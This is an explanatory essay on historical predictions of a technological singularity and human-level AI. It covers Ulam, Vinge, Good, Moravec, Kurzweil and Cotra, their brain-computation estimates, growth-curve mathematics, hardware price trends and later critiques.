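# Predictions of a technological singularity and their use in arguments about existential risk

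## What the singularity predictions claimed

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for present models to describe, usually because machines smarter than people are driving it. Mathematicians, roboticists, inventors and science-fiction writers have predicted one since the 1960s, and several gave dates. Their predictions later became premises in arguments about whether humanity will survive. Some people treat a coming singularity as humanity's best hope of survival, and others as its most likely end. The forecasters used the word in different senses, and much of the later argument depends on which sense a given writer meant.

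### Where the word came from

In *John von Neumann*, a memoir published the year after the mathematician's death in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology. It seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. Ulam wrote only one sentence about the exchange. He gave no date for the singularity, did not mention thinking machines, and left unclear which of the two men chose the word. In complex analysis, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value near an essential singularity, so its behaviour on the way in gives no clue to where it is heading. Both men knew this, but it is not known how seriously either took the analogy.

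Most people now use "singularity" in the sense given to it by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In a 2001 interview, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a scientific panel in 1982. In a short column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was complaining partly as a novelist, because he thought nobody could write a realistic story set more than a century ahead without including a nuclear war that held back progress enough to keep the world intelligible. An essay from the Long Now Foundation explains the black hole comparison with a line from Stephen Hawking,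 that the laws of science and the ability to predict the future would break down at the singularity inside a black hole.

Ten years later, Vinge developed the column into an argument with a predicted date in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a NASA symposium. He listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He argued that any of them would bring "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and he expected this within thirty years. Because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for three decades, Vinge gave a more specific range, writing that he would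 be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge also quoted Ulam's sentence in that paper, but distinguished his own view from it. He thought von Neumann was still talking about normal progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". In his view, without superhumanity the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. In the 2001 interview he put the difference more gently, saying that he and von Neumann agreed that the future would become unknowable but disagreed about the cause. The distinction did not last long in popular use. In the dictionary's next example, a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, a character explains the singularity as a time when change comes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people. The character credits this idea to Vinge, misnamed "Vernor and Vinge", but it is much closer to von Neumann's.

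### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was annoyed that people mixed together different ideas about the singularity. Yudkowsky (2007) separated these ideas into three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

Yudkowsky called one school "accelerating change". Its core claim is that people expect about as much change as they have already lived through, but technology feeds on itself and so brings more. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when new inventions, including AI, will arrive. He listed the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart as advocates, and Alvin Toffler with a question mark.

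Vinge's "event horizon" school holds that all progress so far has come from human brains, so a technology that improves on those brains will produce a future different in kind. In the strong version, predicting a mind requires being at least as smart as it is, so the future after such a technology arrives is absolutely unpredictable.

Yudkowsky classed the British statistician I. J. Good and himself under "intelligence explosion." On this view, intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process produces minds far beyond the human level before it reaches a physical limit.

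The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Moore's law describes the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Extending it past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts both the event horizon, which rules out such descriptions, and the intelligence explosion, since minds running at the speed of transistors would not keep to human engineers' schedule.

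Some people accept one of these claims and reject another. Kurzweil, for example, acknowledged in 2001 that some would call it impossible to see past the event horizon, but replied that people have enough power of abstraction "to make meaningful statements about the nature of life after the Singularity". One can also believe in an intelligence explosion without believing that smooth curves can predict it. If it depends on an idea nobody has had yet, hardware trends won't show when it will happen. Some things could also remain predictable after an intelligence explosion. A weak chess player cannot predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but can predict quite safely that it will win.

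Vinge does not quite fit Yudkowsky's classification, because his 1993 paper took its date from the hardware trend and its mechanism from Good. Yudkowsky also treated the event horizon as the original meaning because he said Vinge had coined the word, which is hard to reconcile with Ulam's memoir. Others credit Good with the idea, as in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Ulam, Good and Vinge can each defensibly be credited, because each originated a different claim. For judging the forecasts, the question of credit matters less than the different evidence each claim needs. A century of price data for computers bears on accelerating change, but only indirectly on whether smarter machines would build still smarter ones.

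### Four forecasters and their dates

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good, a statistician and wartime codebreaker, thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He did not describe how to build one.

Hans Moravec, who worked on robot vision at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He then extrapolated the price of computers to predict when a cheap machine would match the brain.

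Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000 and then, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* entry, retired to write full-time. He based his predicted date range for the singularity largely on the trend in computer hardware, and he doubted that anyone could build a human-level mind before the hardware for it existed.

Kurzweil built systems for recognising text and speech and now works at Google. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) set out the general theory behind his predicted dates, and *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) kept the dates from his earlier books.

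| Forecaster | Published | What he dated | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | More likely than not within the twentieth century |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| Moravec | 1998 | Cheap hardware equal to the brain | The 2020s |
| Kurzweil | 1999, repeated in 2005 and 2024 | Human-level AI, able to pass as human in conversation | 2029 |
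| Kurzweil | 2005, repeated in 2024 | The singularity | Around 2045 |

The dates in the table refer to different events. Moravec's is for hardware, and in *Rise of the Robots*, an article for *Scientific American*, he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, when he expected people to merge with AI and multiply their intelligence millions of times over. Vinge would have used the word for something much closer to Kurzweil's earlier date, so a machine that outthinks people in 2030 would vindicate Vinge but leave Kurzweil's 2045 prediction open. Only Good's date has passed outright.

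### AGI, superintelligence and two other terms

Later forecasters mostly avoid the word "singularity" and predict when something narrower will happen. The most common target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Definitions of AGI vary between authors, and even one author's definition can change. In an interview with Science Friday, a radio programme, Kurzweil described AGI as the stage at which a computer can do anything a human can do. According to a review on JD Supra, a site for legal commentary, he uses a much stricter test in his 2024 book, where the machine must match the top experts in every field. The reviewer gives this as the reason Kurzweil stayed with 2029 while Elon Musk and others named 2025 or 2026.

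Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Good's ultraintelligent machine, which would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", is nearly the same thing. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He doubted that we could learn much about the strong form from the weak one, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight.

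These predictions assume that "smarter" means something when applied to minds that are not human. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) proposed measuring intelligence as an agent's capacity to steer the world efficiently towards its preferences across many domains, which avoids using the human mind as the standard.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because the definition depends only on effects, it can include a system with odd gaps in its abilities and exclude a highly capable one that nobody uses.

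An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A permanent global tyranny would count, even if it killed no one. The definition does not involve AI or speed, so a forecast of a singularity needs further premises to support any conclusion about existential risk.

### Exponential, double exponential and hyperbolic growth

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity has no definite value, as with 1/x at x = 0. Whether a growth curve has one depends on how its doubling time changes.

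A quantity that grows exponentially has a constant doubling time T, so x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T). If it doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years, about a thousandfold in twenty and about a millionfold in forty. It remains finite at every date.

In double exponential growth the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines and computers from the twentieth century and fitted this formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy:

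C = 10^(6 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's formula gives a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second in 1900, about one in 1950, 2.5 billion in 2000 and about 4 × 10²⁶ in 2050. The doubling time shrinks from about four years in 1900 to a little over one year in 2000 and about eight months in 2050. Moravec saw a similar shortening in his own data, from 24 months in the postwar years to 12 months in the late 1990s. But the doubling time in Kurzweil's formula shrinks only by a factor of 3.4 each century and never reaches zero, so this curve is finite at every date too.

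The essay's supporting algebra is less sound than its curve fit. Kurzweil assumed that computing power depends on accumulated knowledge, that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing done, and that spending on computers rises exponentially. These assumptions imply a double exponential, but the solution he wrote down does not follow from them. Its exponent grows only with the square of time, so it rises faster than an exponential but far more slowly than the curve he fitted.

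Hyperbolic growth, unlike exponential growth, becomes infinite in a finite time. For example, if x(t) = 100/(100 − t), with t in years, x starts at 1 and reaches 2 after 50 years, 4 after 75 and 8 after 87.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the doubling times (50 + 25 + 12.5 + ...) add up to exactly 100 years, when the formula divides by zero. A quantity that grew exponentially at x's initial rate of 1 percent a year would have grown less than threefold by then.

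The hyperbola reaches infinity in a finite time because its growth rate rises in proportion to its size. Weaker feedback only delays this. If the growth rate rises with the tenth root of size, the same starting point leads to infinity after 1,000 years instead of 100. This mathematics underlies Sandberg's (2009) remark, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

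Of the three curves, only the hyperbola has a singularity in the mathematical sense, and no real process could follow it all the way. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such growth requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop to fall rapidly towards zero. World population followed a roughly hyperbolic path for a long time, and would have reached infinity in about 2026 had falling fertility not slowed its growth. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) discusses that case and complains that such models had had almost no influence on people who think about a technological singularity.

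None of the dates in the table comes from a hyperbola. Kurzweil acknowledged in 2001 that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and in 2024 he called the word "singularity" a metaphor for the present inability to comprehend so radical a shift. A curve that stays finite has no point that marks the singularity, so the forecaster has to choose a threshold on other grounds. According to a reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), the year 2045 comes largely from extrapolating hardware progress and combining the result with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society. For human-level AI, Moravec and Kurzweil both used the computing power of the brain as the threshold.

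## How Moravec and Kurzweil compared computers with the brain

To predict when cheap hardware will match the brain, a forecaster needs to know how fast computing gets cheaper and how many operations per second it would take to match a brain. Price records supply the first number, but the second is much harder to get because a brain doesn't execute instructions that anyone could count. Moravec estimated how fast a computer must run to do the job of one small piece of the brain, then scaled up to the whole brain. Kurzweil based his estimate on the number of connections between neurons. Their estimates differ by a factor of 200, yet both expected a $1,000 machine to match the brain in the 2020s.

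### Moravec's retina calculation

Moravec chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it fairly well and roboticists had already written programs that did some of the same work. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain. Each carries signals about edges or movement in one patch of the image, which the retina detects as differences in light across space or over time.

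Moravec estimated that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection, so a million detections take 100 million instructions. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, so a computer must run a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second), to match it. By his figures, the brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres and is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations a second, for the whole brain.

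Moravec's estimate was for efficient programs that do the work of whole assemblies of about a thousand neurons without copying how the neurons do it. Divided among the brain's 100 billion neurons, it comes to 1,000 instructions a second for each. Moravec accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in that second.

Scaling up from the retina is the most doubtful step. In Moravec's *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) he supposed that neurons throughout the brain work about as hard as those in the visual system. Anders Sandberg had already questioned this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a set of replies from readers of the article. The retina is flat, stereotyped and highly optimised, he pointed out, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute a good deal more. He also thought Moravec should have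 scaled by the number of neurons, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina. (Sandberg took this to mean that Moravec's figure was too small, but a smaller multiple makes it ten to a hundred times too large.)

Moravec gave an evolutionary argument for comparing the retina with the brain by volume. Two small neurons use about as much of an animal's resources as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximise computation per unit of volume rather than per neuron. He conceded that an estimate based on the retina could still be too high or too low. The retina has to be thin and transparent, which may have made its computation unusually dense, or may have ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain could use.

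Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power in two ways, one of which used Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each one. At chess, Deep Blue was therefore worth about 3 million MIPS (million instructions per second), a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the two nearly equal, as they were. But nobody had measured that fraction. If it were one part in 3,000, the same match would imply a brain a hundred times more powerful than Moravec estimated.

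John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, drew the opposite conclusion from Deep Blue. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) argued that chess programs use brute computation to make up for mechanisms they lack. By his estimate, Deep Blue used many millions of times as much computation as a human player. If he is right, we can infer almost nothing about Kasparov's brain from Deep Blue's speed.

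The other check used memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, or 100 million megabytes in total. Computers have tended to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, so a machine with that much memory should run at about 100 million MIPS, which agrees with the other estimate. Sandberg thought a byte per synapse fitted experience with neural modelling. The ratio of memory to speed is weaker support, because Moravec said that it holds for computers since people configure them to work at a human pace, and that it fails for flight controllers and security cameras.

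### How the estimate moved between 1974 and 1998

The figure of 10¹⁴ was a hundred times Moravec's first estimate. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled how he revised it. In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits and arrived at roughly a trillion (10¹²) operations a second. The computers available to AI researchers could perform about a million. In 1974 he wrote up the argument and proposed wiring together a million of the new single-chip computers, which he thought would take about ten years and a few billion dollars with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme.

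Two years after an earlier estimate, Moravec (1976) compared computers with the brain in two ways in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He first estimated that human vision performs 10,000 simple operations per second, each on a million-pixel image. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times slower. He then treated the brain as 40 billion neurons that could each switch on or off a thousand times a second, and again found a gap of about a million times. He expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and another tenfold in the next five, which would make human-equivalent hardware available for $1 million in about ten years.

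| Year of estimate | Operations per second | Method | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Switching in brains and circuits | Special project, a few billion dollars | About ten years later |
| 1976 | About a million PDP-10s, or roughly 10¹² | Vision, and switching in neurons | $1 million | About ten years later |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled by neuron count | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
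| 1988 | 10¹³ | The same | $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled by volume | $1,000 personal computer | Before 2030 |

An Apollo programme for AI never came. By the end of the 1970s Moravec hoped for a supercomputer in about 20 years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did, but by the mid-1980s he had given up on that too. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) explained what had gone wrong. AI researchers worked on $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Their budgets per machine fell as fast as computing got cheaper, so a typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS for three decades.

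The later forecasts are for a $1,000 machine because Moravec had concluded that humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people. He thought nobody would use a $20 million computer to produce one artificial human when real humans were plentiful.

### What Moravec predicted in 1988

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, used Moravec as an example of how comparisons with biology mislead forecasters. He imagined a scene in 1988 in which Moravec presents his new book and predicts strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts". In this account, the failure of that prediction has already refuted the method.

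Readers of the dialogue, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, went back to the book and objected, because the passage that mentions 2010 is a conditional forecast about hardware. If computing kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach ten trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030.

Moravec gave later dates for machine intelligence. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, so by about 2028. In the book's opening sentence, quoted by Kirkus Reviews (1988), he wrote that he believed "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", so by 2038. By "human equivalence" he may have meant a machine that thinks like a person, or only a personal computer with enough power to do so, but neither reading gives 2010. In Yudkowsky's dialogue,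 the supercomputer date seems to have become a date for AI.

Yudkowsky suggested in reply that Moravec might have updated a failing argument by 1998, after ten more years had passed. But the date for the $1,000 machine hardly changed between the two books. Moravec raised the threshold tenfold, but newer price data showed computing getting cheaper faster than before, which roughly cancelled the increase. (In 2004 Moravec remembered the 1988 forecast as a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030, but the book gave a price of $1,000.) Moravec's 1976 essay is a better example of a failed date, since he thought then that human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade".

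The supercomputer forecast came true early. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their speed at more than ten trillion operations a second. Human-level AI did not follow by 2010, or soon after. So Yudkowsky was wrong about what the book predicted but made a fair point about its method, since enough hardware can exist for years without anyone knowing how to build human-level AI with it.

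### Kurzweil's count of connections

Kurzweil took 100 billion neurons, gave each an average of 1,000 connections, and assumed that every connection performs 200 calculations a second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

Kurzweil called his result conservatively high. Sandberg had reached 10¹⁶ pulses a second in much the same way in his reply to Moravec. Sandberg grouped the neurons of the cortex into about 10⁸ columns and linked each column to 1 percent of the others, which gives 10¹⁴ links. He then assumed that each link carries 100 pulses a second.

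Moravec disliked this way of counting. He wrote that a network's structure greatly affects how much useful work a given amount of switching produces, and that the final computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it". His objection partly explains the factor of 200, because Kurzweil's number is closer to the computation needed to reproduce what the brain's parts do, and Moravec's is closer to the computation needed to get the same results by any efficient means.

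Kurzweil's fitted price curve reached 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 around 2023, and for one cent around 2037. By about 2049, $1,000 would buy the equivalent of every human brain on Earth. Elsewhere in the same essay, he predicted that personal computers would match a brain around 2020. His figure for matching a brain was 200 times Moravec's, yet his dates fell in the same decade, partly because from 2000 onwards his curve assumed the simple arithmetic that neural networks use. He took this to be at least 100 times cheaper than calculation on an ordinary processor, a difference he equated with about six years of progress.

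Kurzweil wrote that an error of orders of magnitude in the estimate of the brain's computing power would "only shift the prediction by a relatively small number of years". If computing power per dollar doubles every T years and the estimate is too low by a factor k, the predicted date slips by T × log₂(k) years. A tenfold error is about 3.3 doublings, so it delays the date by a little over three years if power doubles every year, and by under seven if it doubles every two. A hundredfold error delays it by about seven to thirteen years.

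The argument is sound, but it depends on how long computing power per dollar takes to double. The gap between Moravec's estimate and Kurzweil's shifts the forecast by less than eight years if the doubling time is one year, about 15 years if it is two, and 23 years if it is three. For anyone relying on this kind of forecast, the trend in chip prices therefore matters more than the estimate of the brain's computing power.

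A few people think both men greatly underestimated the brain's computing power because a single neuron does far more than switch on and off. Paul Hughes argued in the 1998 commentaries that Moravec would have to raise his estimate at least a hundredfold if microtubules, protein filaments that form part of a cell's internal skeleton, play a vital part in the brain's computing. Włodzisław Duch of Nicolaus Copernicus University replied that there was no evidence that they do. All complex cells have microtubules, and standard electrical models already describe the behaviour of isolated neurons very well.

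Moravec instead answered that his calculation starts from what a whole piece of retina accomplishes, so it already includes whatever happens inside the cells. This works as long as microtubules contribute no more to computation in the rest of the brain than they do in the retina. Extra computation inside each cell would, however, add to Kurzweil's count.

### Whether fast hardware is enough

Moravec and Kurzweil both thought that a computer would need more than speed to become intelligent. Kurzweil called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and considered the software more important. Moravec, in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), a more technical version of his essay, blamed the millionfold gap for AI's disappointing progress. McCarthy replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976) that faster hardware was not necessary, because existing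 computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. He added that with the ideas then current, even a billion times the processing power might not be enough.

McCarthy accepted the hardware trend. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), notes he wrote at the request of Harvard University Press, he called the book's extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". In 2007 he still maintained that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Nobody has shown this, and today's leading AI systems use far more computation than a PDP-10 could supply. But he had conceded in 1976 that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase, and that concession has held up better than his main claim.

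The economist Robin Hanson raised a related objection in the 1998 commentaries. Moravec's evidence that AI improves in step with hardware came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson noted that many researchers had avoided those fields because they thought progress there was limited by processing speed. They had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and faster chips would not necessarily help with those. Duch made a similar point about Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second and had produced little.

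Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if someone gave a few researchers enormous computers overnight, but he thought computing power was what limited progress at the time. In his toy model, the price of computing halves every year, and 1,000 researchers, each with a 100-MIPS workstation, reach full AI in year 20. Firing all but ten of them and spending the savings on supercomputers brings the date forward only to year 14, and then only if ten people can make all the discoveries. He doubted they could, because finding good designs takes a lot of trial and error. Hanson replied that a complete model would have to specify how many trials AI needs and how fast researchers can make them. Neither man had those numbers, so the toy model shows how little extra spending speeds up the hardware, but not when the software would be ready.

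Kurzweil proposed to get the software by copying the brain. Researchers would first slice up a frozen brain and record every neuron, connection and neurotransmitter concentration. Later, they would scan a living brain by sending billions of blood-cell-sized robots through its capillaries, which he expected to be viable by 2030. Copying the brain addresses McCarthy's worry about missing ideas, because the brain is a design that already works, but it makes the date of AI depend on scanning technology as well as on chips. In the same essay, Kurzweil mentioned training large neural networks and having them read all of the world's literature, which is much closer to what AI developers later did.

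### What $1,000 buys

By 2009 computing power was getting cheaper faster than at least one forecast based on Moravec's threshold had predicted. The Foresight Institute's *hepp human equivalent processing power* (2009) reported that graphics chips offered a couple of trillion operations a second for roughly $500. Its author had expected a machine that met Moravec's threshold to cost $1,000 around 2020, but had not accounted for how fast graphics hardware would improve. At the 2009 price, 10¹⁴ operations a second cost about $25,000.

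According to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay that checks Kurzweil's forecasts, $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ operations a second by 2023, but the data Kurzweil published in 2024 showed a figure two orders of magnitude lower. That figure, about 10¹⁴, is Moravec's threshold, and it was reached within the decade Moravec had named.

Moravec's forecast succeeded partly because the machines changed. He was forecasting general-purpose computers, which he estimated may need ten or more times the resources of a machine specialised for one task, but the most recent record-holder in Kurzweil's data is a Google chip built for neural networks. In the 1998 commentaries, the engineer Dan Clemmensen had warned that the assumption of a general-purpose machine might not hold, and suggested that cheap reprogrammable chips could reach Moravec's target sooner. If only general-purpose computing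 counted, Moravec's date might slip by several years. Kurzweil has less excuse, because his curve had always assumed the less demanding calculations used in neural networks.

The 2009 and 2023 figures are rough and not perfectly comparable, but together they imply that computing per dollar doubled about every three years. At that pace, $1,000 buys about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2026. If computing per dollar had instead doubled every year after 2023, $1,000 would buy 8 × 10¹⁴. Both figures are extrapolations, not actual prices, but they are far enough from the two forecasts to settle the comparison. They are two to eight times Moravec's estimate for the brain and 1% to 4% of Kurzweil's. Kurzweil's 2001 formula gives about 10¹⁷ for 2026, which is more than a hundred times too high.

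If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every three years, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second around 2046. The 2025 essay gives a lower likely range, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶, for 2045, the year Kurzweil predicted for the singularity.

This matters less for AI because Moravec was wrong about who would pay. At 2026 prices on these estimates, hardware for Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second costs between $25,000 and $100,000, which a small company can afford. When David Villa, another of the 1998 commentators, asked why nobody should spend $20 million on a human-level machine straight away, Moravec answered that the real cost would be hundreds of millions at least and that too few people saw a need for it. AI companies have since spent far more than that. The $1,000 threshold is still useful for judging when a machine might become cheaper than a worker, but serious work can now begin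 before machines reach it.

Both men also estimated the price of a machine that could run a mind, but the mind would have to be trained first. Moravec recognized this in 1998 and expected factories to train the program on computers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's own, then copy it into each robot. Neither his dates nor Kurzweil's include the cost of that training, which was the starting point of the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI.

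## Forecasts from the computation needed to train AI

By 2020 a supercomputer in Japan could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, over a thousand times the 10¹⁴ that Moravec estimated for the brain in 1998 and over five times Kurzweil's figure. Yet nobody had built human-level AI, partly because training a modern AI system takes far more computation than running it.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, published *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. It estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020, and when somebody would be able to pay for it. Cotra kept the older method's comparison with biology and its extrapolation of hardware prices, but she made the comparison in six different ways and gave a probability for each year instead of a single date.

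### Six estimates of the training cost

Cotra started from a 2020 report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who concluded that the brain probably performs the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, noted that most experts had given figures in this range and that a simple count gives a figure in the middle of it, since the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is worth roughly one operation. Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures are also in the range. Cotra took 10¹⁵ as her central estimate and assumed that an AI system would need ten times as much, because AI designs in 2020 seemed to use computation less efficiently than brains do.

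To get from running a system to training it, she used a formula that amounts to this:

training computation = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the system performs per second of experience. N is the number of training examples it needs, which rises with the size of the network. H, the "effective horizon length", is how many seconds of experience go into each example, or roughly how long the system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Alexander gives the example of someone playing a slot machine, who learns the result within a second, and someone starting a company, who might wait ten years. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

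Suppose F is 10¹⁶ and H is 10⁴ seconds, or about three hours. N is about 10¹³, based on the summary of Cotra's figures in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Training then requires 10³³ operations, which would take the Japanese supercomputer roughly 300 million years.

Cotra used short, medium and long values of H for three of her estimates, or "anchors", and based the other three more directly on biology. Each anchor's weight is her probability that it is about right.

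| Anchor | Operations needed (rounded) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, H of seconds to minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, H of hours to days | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, H of months to years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

These are Alexander's round numbers. Cotra's own medians for the brain-sized networks run somewhat higher, from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸.

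The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ operations a second by the billion seconds (32 years) it takes a person to reach peak productivity. Cotra thought the result was far too low. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had already been trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text, and DeepMind's AlphaStar had played the video game StarCraft for 10,000 lifetimes. She raised the estimate a thousandfold and still gave it little weight, reasoning that if such a cheap training run could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have produced it already.

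For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that 10²¹ animals had been alive at any moment over 10¹⁶ seconds, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm. The genome anchor assumes that the network has as many adjustable values as human DNA has bytes of information, which is 750 million. The reasoning is that evolution searched through compact recipes for brains, which is easier than searching through brains themselves. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design a similar recipe.

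### When somebody could pay for it

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so 10³³ of them would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets to make training affordable. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Halving had recently taken three or four years, but she expected new chips to restore the older trend. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. The largest budget for a single training run would grow from about $1 million for AlphaStar to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached about 1 percent of a country's GDP.

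A simplified version of her calculation uses a single anchor of 10³³ operations and assumes that algorithms improve as fast as hardware. By 2025 each has improved fourfold, which cuts the cost from $10¹⁶ to about $6 × 10¹⁴. That is still about 600,000 times the budget of $10⁹, a gap of about 19 doublings. Hardware and algorithms each contribute 0.4 of a doubling per year and spending contributes 0.5, for a total of 1.3, so the gap closes about 15 years later, in 2040.

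At that pace, a tenfold error in the anchor moves the date by only two and a half years, so anchors that differ by a factor of 10¹⁷ can produce dates within a few decades of one another. Cotra's full model gave a later median than the example, partly because it included the anchors that require more computation. She put the probability of transformative AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

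Alexander tested the model by reweighting the anchors, cutting the spending limit to 0.1 percent of GDP, slowing the fall in hardware prices and speeding up algorithmic progress, all at once. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, which he took to mean that the changes didn't matter much. But smaller budgets and a slower fall in hardware prices delay AI, while faster algorithmic progress brings it forward, so the changes partly cancelled out. The test therefore could not show how much the assumption about algorithmic progress mattered by itself.

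### Yudkowsky's objection

In a December 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*, Yudkowsky argued that Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AI will arrive in the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That forecast sounds absurd because we know that brains and chips use energy differently. In his view they will use computation just as differently, and comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we don't know the details.

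On his account, the date of AGI depends on how much hardware exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at a given level of knowledge, but forecasters can graph only the amount of hardware.

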